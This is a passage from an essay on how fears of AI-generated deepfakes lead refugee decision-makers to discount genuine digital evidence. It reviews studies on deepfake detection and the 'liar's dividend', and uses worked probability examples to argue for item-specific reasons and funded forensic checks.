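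Practice may not help either. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* (Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht) describes a study in which participants who were told how well they had spotted deepfakes became more suspicious of later videos but no more accurate. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which only 21.6% of participants identified the one deepfake among five videos, when guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People who saw only real videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people who saw a mixture.

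Researchers at University College Cork studied social media posts about the war in Ukraine. Much of the misinformation they analysed consisted of people calling real footage a deepfake, according to The Irish Times' *University College Cork study finds ‘deepfakes’ from Ukraine war undermining trust* (2023).

Refugee officials spend longer on the evidence than these participants did, and they can ask questions about it. Their warning might also come months earlier, in a training course, whereas Ternovski's participants read theirs directly above the video. But officials hear about fraud every week, and a repeated warning could have a larger effect than a single one. Tan and colleagues' participants rejected about half of the genuine receipts, although the researchers had told all of them that some pictures might be AI-made and had no unwarned group for comparison.

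Suppose, for illustration, that a warning raised the rate at which officials reject documents by about 10 percentage points, as it did for viewers of the Romney clip. In the earlier example, 40 of every 100 true claimants and 10 of every 100 false ones had a warrant. Officials would reject about 4 more of the 40 warrants and 1 more of the 10. The remaining warrants would still favour true claimants by 4 to 1, so officials would use less evidence, and it would be no better than before.

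### Who gains by calling real evidence fake

In refugee cases, a government's lawyers might gain from calling a claimant's evidence fake, and so, less directly, might the persecuting state, which can deny that a massacre on video ever happened. Claimants have no reason to say this about their own evidence.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such denials work in politics. In five experiments between 2021 and 2022, 15,287 Americans read or watched real reports of embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false and misleading.

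In the two experiments that used both text and video, false denials of written reports raised support for the politician by between 0.15 and 0.24 standard deviations compared with no response. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read the written report without a denial opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. The denials mostly failed against video, although blaming political opponents for the story raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in one of the two experiments.

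Those experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested the idea again at the beginning of 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. They showed a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with the claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read an apology from the politician, and the other half read a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

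Participants who read the false denial rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. But an apology for being drunk is an admission, so politicians who deny it may look better simply because they have not confessed. The researchers estimated that the belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the advantage. The study shows that a denial can make people doubt a real video, but not that a denial works better than silence.

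Most refugee evidence, such as letters, scanned court papers and human rights reports, is closer to Schiff's written reports than to the videos, and a bare denial worked best against text. However, the voters in these experiments had party loyalties that a refugee judge should not have, and they did not have to justify their decisions in writing.

Lawyers have tried similar denials in court, with little success so far. In a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the company's lawyers failed to get a video dismissed as a deepfake (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). An academic at the university fears that if the tactic spreads, jurors will give authentic footage little or no weight.

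### How judges and jurors have reacted

Studies of people who decide cases are more reassuring than the surveys. In September 2023 researchers at Swansea University filmed a fictional criminal trial that depended on a real video of an airstrike in Yemen, and showed it to mock jurors. Deepfakes were not central to the jurors' discussions. According to Jenkins and colleagues, the jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert who had analysed it. But they were bothered that the person who made the video was not available to testify.

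Refugee hearings rarely have an expert on the claimant's photographs, so the main source of the jurors' confidence would usually be missing. The jurors' main doubt would fully apply, because the person who took the photograph, such as a sister who photographed an injury, is usually thousands of miles away.

*New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) reports interviews with 12 International Criminal Court (ICC) judges, one recently retired, held between October 2022 and March 2025. The judges did not see AI as a major threat to evidence from ordinary people's phones, but they thought judges and lawyers needed more training. ICC judges work with professional investigators, and many of the interviews may predate the most convincing image generators. In a 2024 judgment on Mali, ICC judges put considerable emphasis on independent corroboration of journalists' videos,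 and a single refugee can seldom supply such corroboration.

An Ontario judge took a similar view in a 2025 criminal case, *R v Medow*, in which the defence questioned a video of the accused's altercation with police. According to Merminod and colleagues, he accepted that realistic deepfakes are widespread and could threaten the justice system, but declined to infer that somebody had altered this video to incriminate the accused. Dashti wants courts to draw this distinction between knowing about the technology and distrusting a particular exhibit.

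Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off their squad. Forensic experts later found no sign that the video had been manipulated. The officer who made the arrest said he had relied on his "naked eye". Ternovski and colleagues cite the case as a warning that officials, as well as partisan voters, dismiss real video as fake. Gurdev Singh's judge also relied on the naked eye when he rejected the party card.

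None of these studies tested officials who decide refugee claims. The mock jury's task was the most similar, because jurors had to weigh a video from a distant war with other evidence and give each other reasons. But jurors in a criminal trial start from the presumption of innocence, so they can naturally accept or reject the video without judging the person who brought it.

### What zero weight does to a true claim

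Suppose a decision-maker hears an unimpressive interview and thinks there is a 25% chance that the story is true, or odds of 1 to 3. The claimant then produces a warrant. With the earlier likelihood ratio of 4, the odds become 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. If the decision-maker gives the warrant no weight, the probability stays at 25%.

Counting people in the same example shows who is harmed. Of 400 claimants with equally unimpressive interviews, 100 have true stories and 300 have false ones. Warrants are available to 40 of the first group and 30 of the second. Assume the decision depends only on whether the story is more likely true than not, as the first stage of the British test roughly requires.

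| Claimants | Decision-maker weighs the warrant | Decision-maker ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 true, with a warrant | Believed | Disbelieved |
| 60 true, without one | Disbelieved | Disbelieved |
| 30 false, with a warrant | Believed | Disbelieved |
| 270 false, without one | Disbelieved | Disbelieved |
| Wrong decisions | 90 | 100 |

Ignoring the warrants prevents 30 mistaken grants of protection and causes 40 mistaken refusals. Total errors rise only from 90 to 100, but more of them are mistaken refusals, which can lead to torture or death. The people wrongly refused as a result are the 40 out of 100 with true claims who managed to get real documents out.

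The problem remains under the lower British threshold for human rights claims. If a true story meant a one-in-four risk of serious harm on return and a false one meant no risk, the claimant's overall risk would be about 14% if the decision-maker gave weight to the warrant and about 6% if not. The claim would therefore pass the one-in-ten test only if the warrant counted.

Easier forgery can justify giving documents less weight. If it doubled the share of false claimants with a warrant, from 10 to 20 in every 100, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2, and the claimant who started at 25% would reach only 40%. That claimant would properly lose under the balance of probabilities, even though the loss resulted from other people's forgeries. But a claimant who started at 40% would still reach 57%. A decision-maker who gives the warrant no weight is assuming, without evidence, that false claimants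 have warrants as often as true ones do.

Another danger is that officials discount documents in one direction only. If documents carry no weight, an official has no reason to count their absence against a claimant. An official who ignores warrants when claimants file them, but counts the lack of one against everyone else, leaves claimants with warrants at 25% and lowers the rest to about 18%, so the practice can only hurt claimants.

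### What officials can say for discounting

Officials have serious reasons to discount digital evidence. They receive more documents than anyone could verify, as the Upper Tribunal accepted in QC's case, and many files cannot be checked safely or reliably.

Discounting all digital evidence also treats claimants alike. A decision-maker who gives weight to polished scans rewards people who can pay a forger. Judging each item by eye is hardly better, because students in the SynCred-Bench test rejected many genuine images. A claimant could reasonably prefer a small, uniform reduction in the weight of every scan to having a decision-maker guess from its appearance whether a particular scan is genuine.

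Heaton, Cleary and Navin (2026), in *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, argue that people have less confidence in courts in general if they think fabricated evidence can win. They point out that the deepfake in the American case *Mendones* was discovered because its makers had used obsolete technology, and that later ones will be harder to spot. But they consider wrongly rejecting real evidence equally dangerous to public confidence, so their argument supports careful scrutiny rather than giving all digital evidence less weight.

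These reasons support giving a scan less weight than it had in 2020, but not setting it aside unread, which EU law has forbidden since the ruling in LH's case. An official could in theory comply with that ruling by reading every document and believing none of them. The duty to give reasons is the main safeguard against that. British judges can reject a weak document in one sentence, but that sentence has to explain why. "AI could have made this" is equally true of every scan, so it doesn't give the claimant a specific objection to answer or an appeal judge any reasoning to review.

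A fair rule would separate doubts about a type of evidence from doubts about a particular item. A decision-maker may find that a scan adds only a little support to a claim because untraceable scans are now easy to make. Treating the scan as worse than others of its type, or giving it no weight, should require a reason specific to that scan. Finding that the claimant lied should require still more, including some sign that the claimant knew the scan was fake.

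### Alternatives, and who cannot use them

Giving specific reasons takes the state very little effort. An official might write that a summons names a court that closed two years earlier, or that a claimant still had access to a Facebook account but would not open it. A claimant can reply to either point. Dashti also proposes that judges state what a doubt affects, so that vague unease about technology does not lead them to exclude the evidence or disbelieve the person. In a refugee decision, the equivalent is to record how much weight the official gave each central item of evidence.

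Nobody asked the Bangladeshi man MHK how he got his photographs, and notice and a chance to reply would have helped him. The objection to notice is that it tells a forger what to fix. Officials can reduce this risk by asking about a picture at the interview, before the claimant has time to prepare. Written notice suits doubts that the claimant can answer only by finding something, such as the original Arabic text of a letter. It is less useful to people in detention, people the authorities keep moving between addresses, and people without a lawyer, who may not understand what it asks for.

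Publicly funded checks would do more for poor claimants. NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025) puts the cost of a digital forensic expert in the United States at a few hundred dollars for hourly consulting to several thousand dollars per project. At $3,000 each, examining 1,000 photographs would cost $3 million, and many reports would be inconclusive. A state would therefore have to choose which evidence to check. A check is most useful when its result could change the decision, which is more likely for a claimant at 25% than for one at 2% or 90%.

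Who pays for expert evidence is an urgent question because courts may start to expect it. In 2021 a judge of Ontario's Court of Appeal wrote in a criminal case, *R v Aslami*, that some kinds of digital evidence may need an expert to authenticate them. A prosecutor's office can afford an expert, but if refugee judges adopted the same expectation without funding for claimants, they would exclude people whose evidence is genuine but who cannot pay to have it checked. If a government refuses to fund a check, it should at least not hold the missing report against the claimant.

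Decision-makers can also rely more on witnesses and on doctors who examine claimants in the country of refuge, since AI has weakened both much less than scans and letters. This helps a man whose scars match his account, or an activist whose former colleague lives in the same city. It does not help someone whose only witnesses are still at home and would put themselves at risk by joining a video hearing. Threats and many beatings leave no marks. A person who fears future punishment, such as a convert or an army deserter who has not been caught, has no injury to show a doctor.

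Giving live witnesses more weight would also raise the price of false ones. The alleged London sellers offered people willing to vouch for strangers, and their customers would turn to that service if photographs no longer persuaded anyone. Judges would need more hearing time to question such witnesses properly.

An official who expects a doctor or a live witness instead of a scan is still demanding corroboration, but of a more expensive kind. British law limits the harm, because missing evidence counts against claimants only if they could reasonably have obtained it. To apply this rule, the official has to ask why a claimant has no doctor or witness to call, and accept that for many people a photographed summons was the only corroboration they could get.
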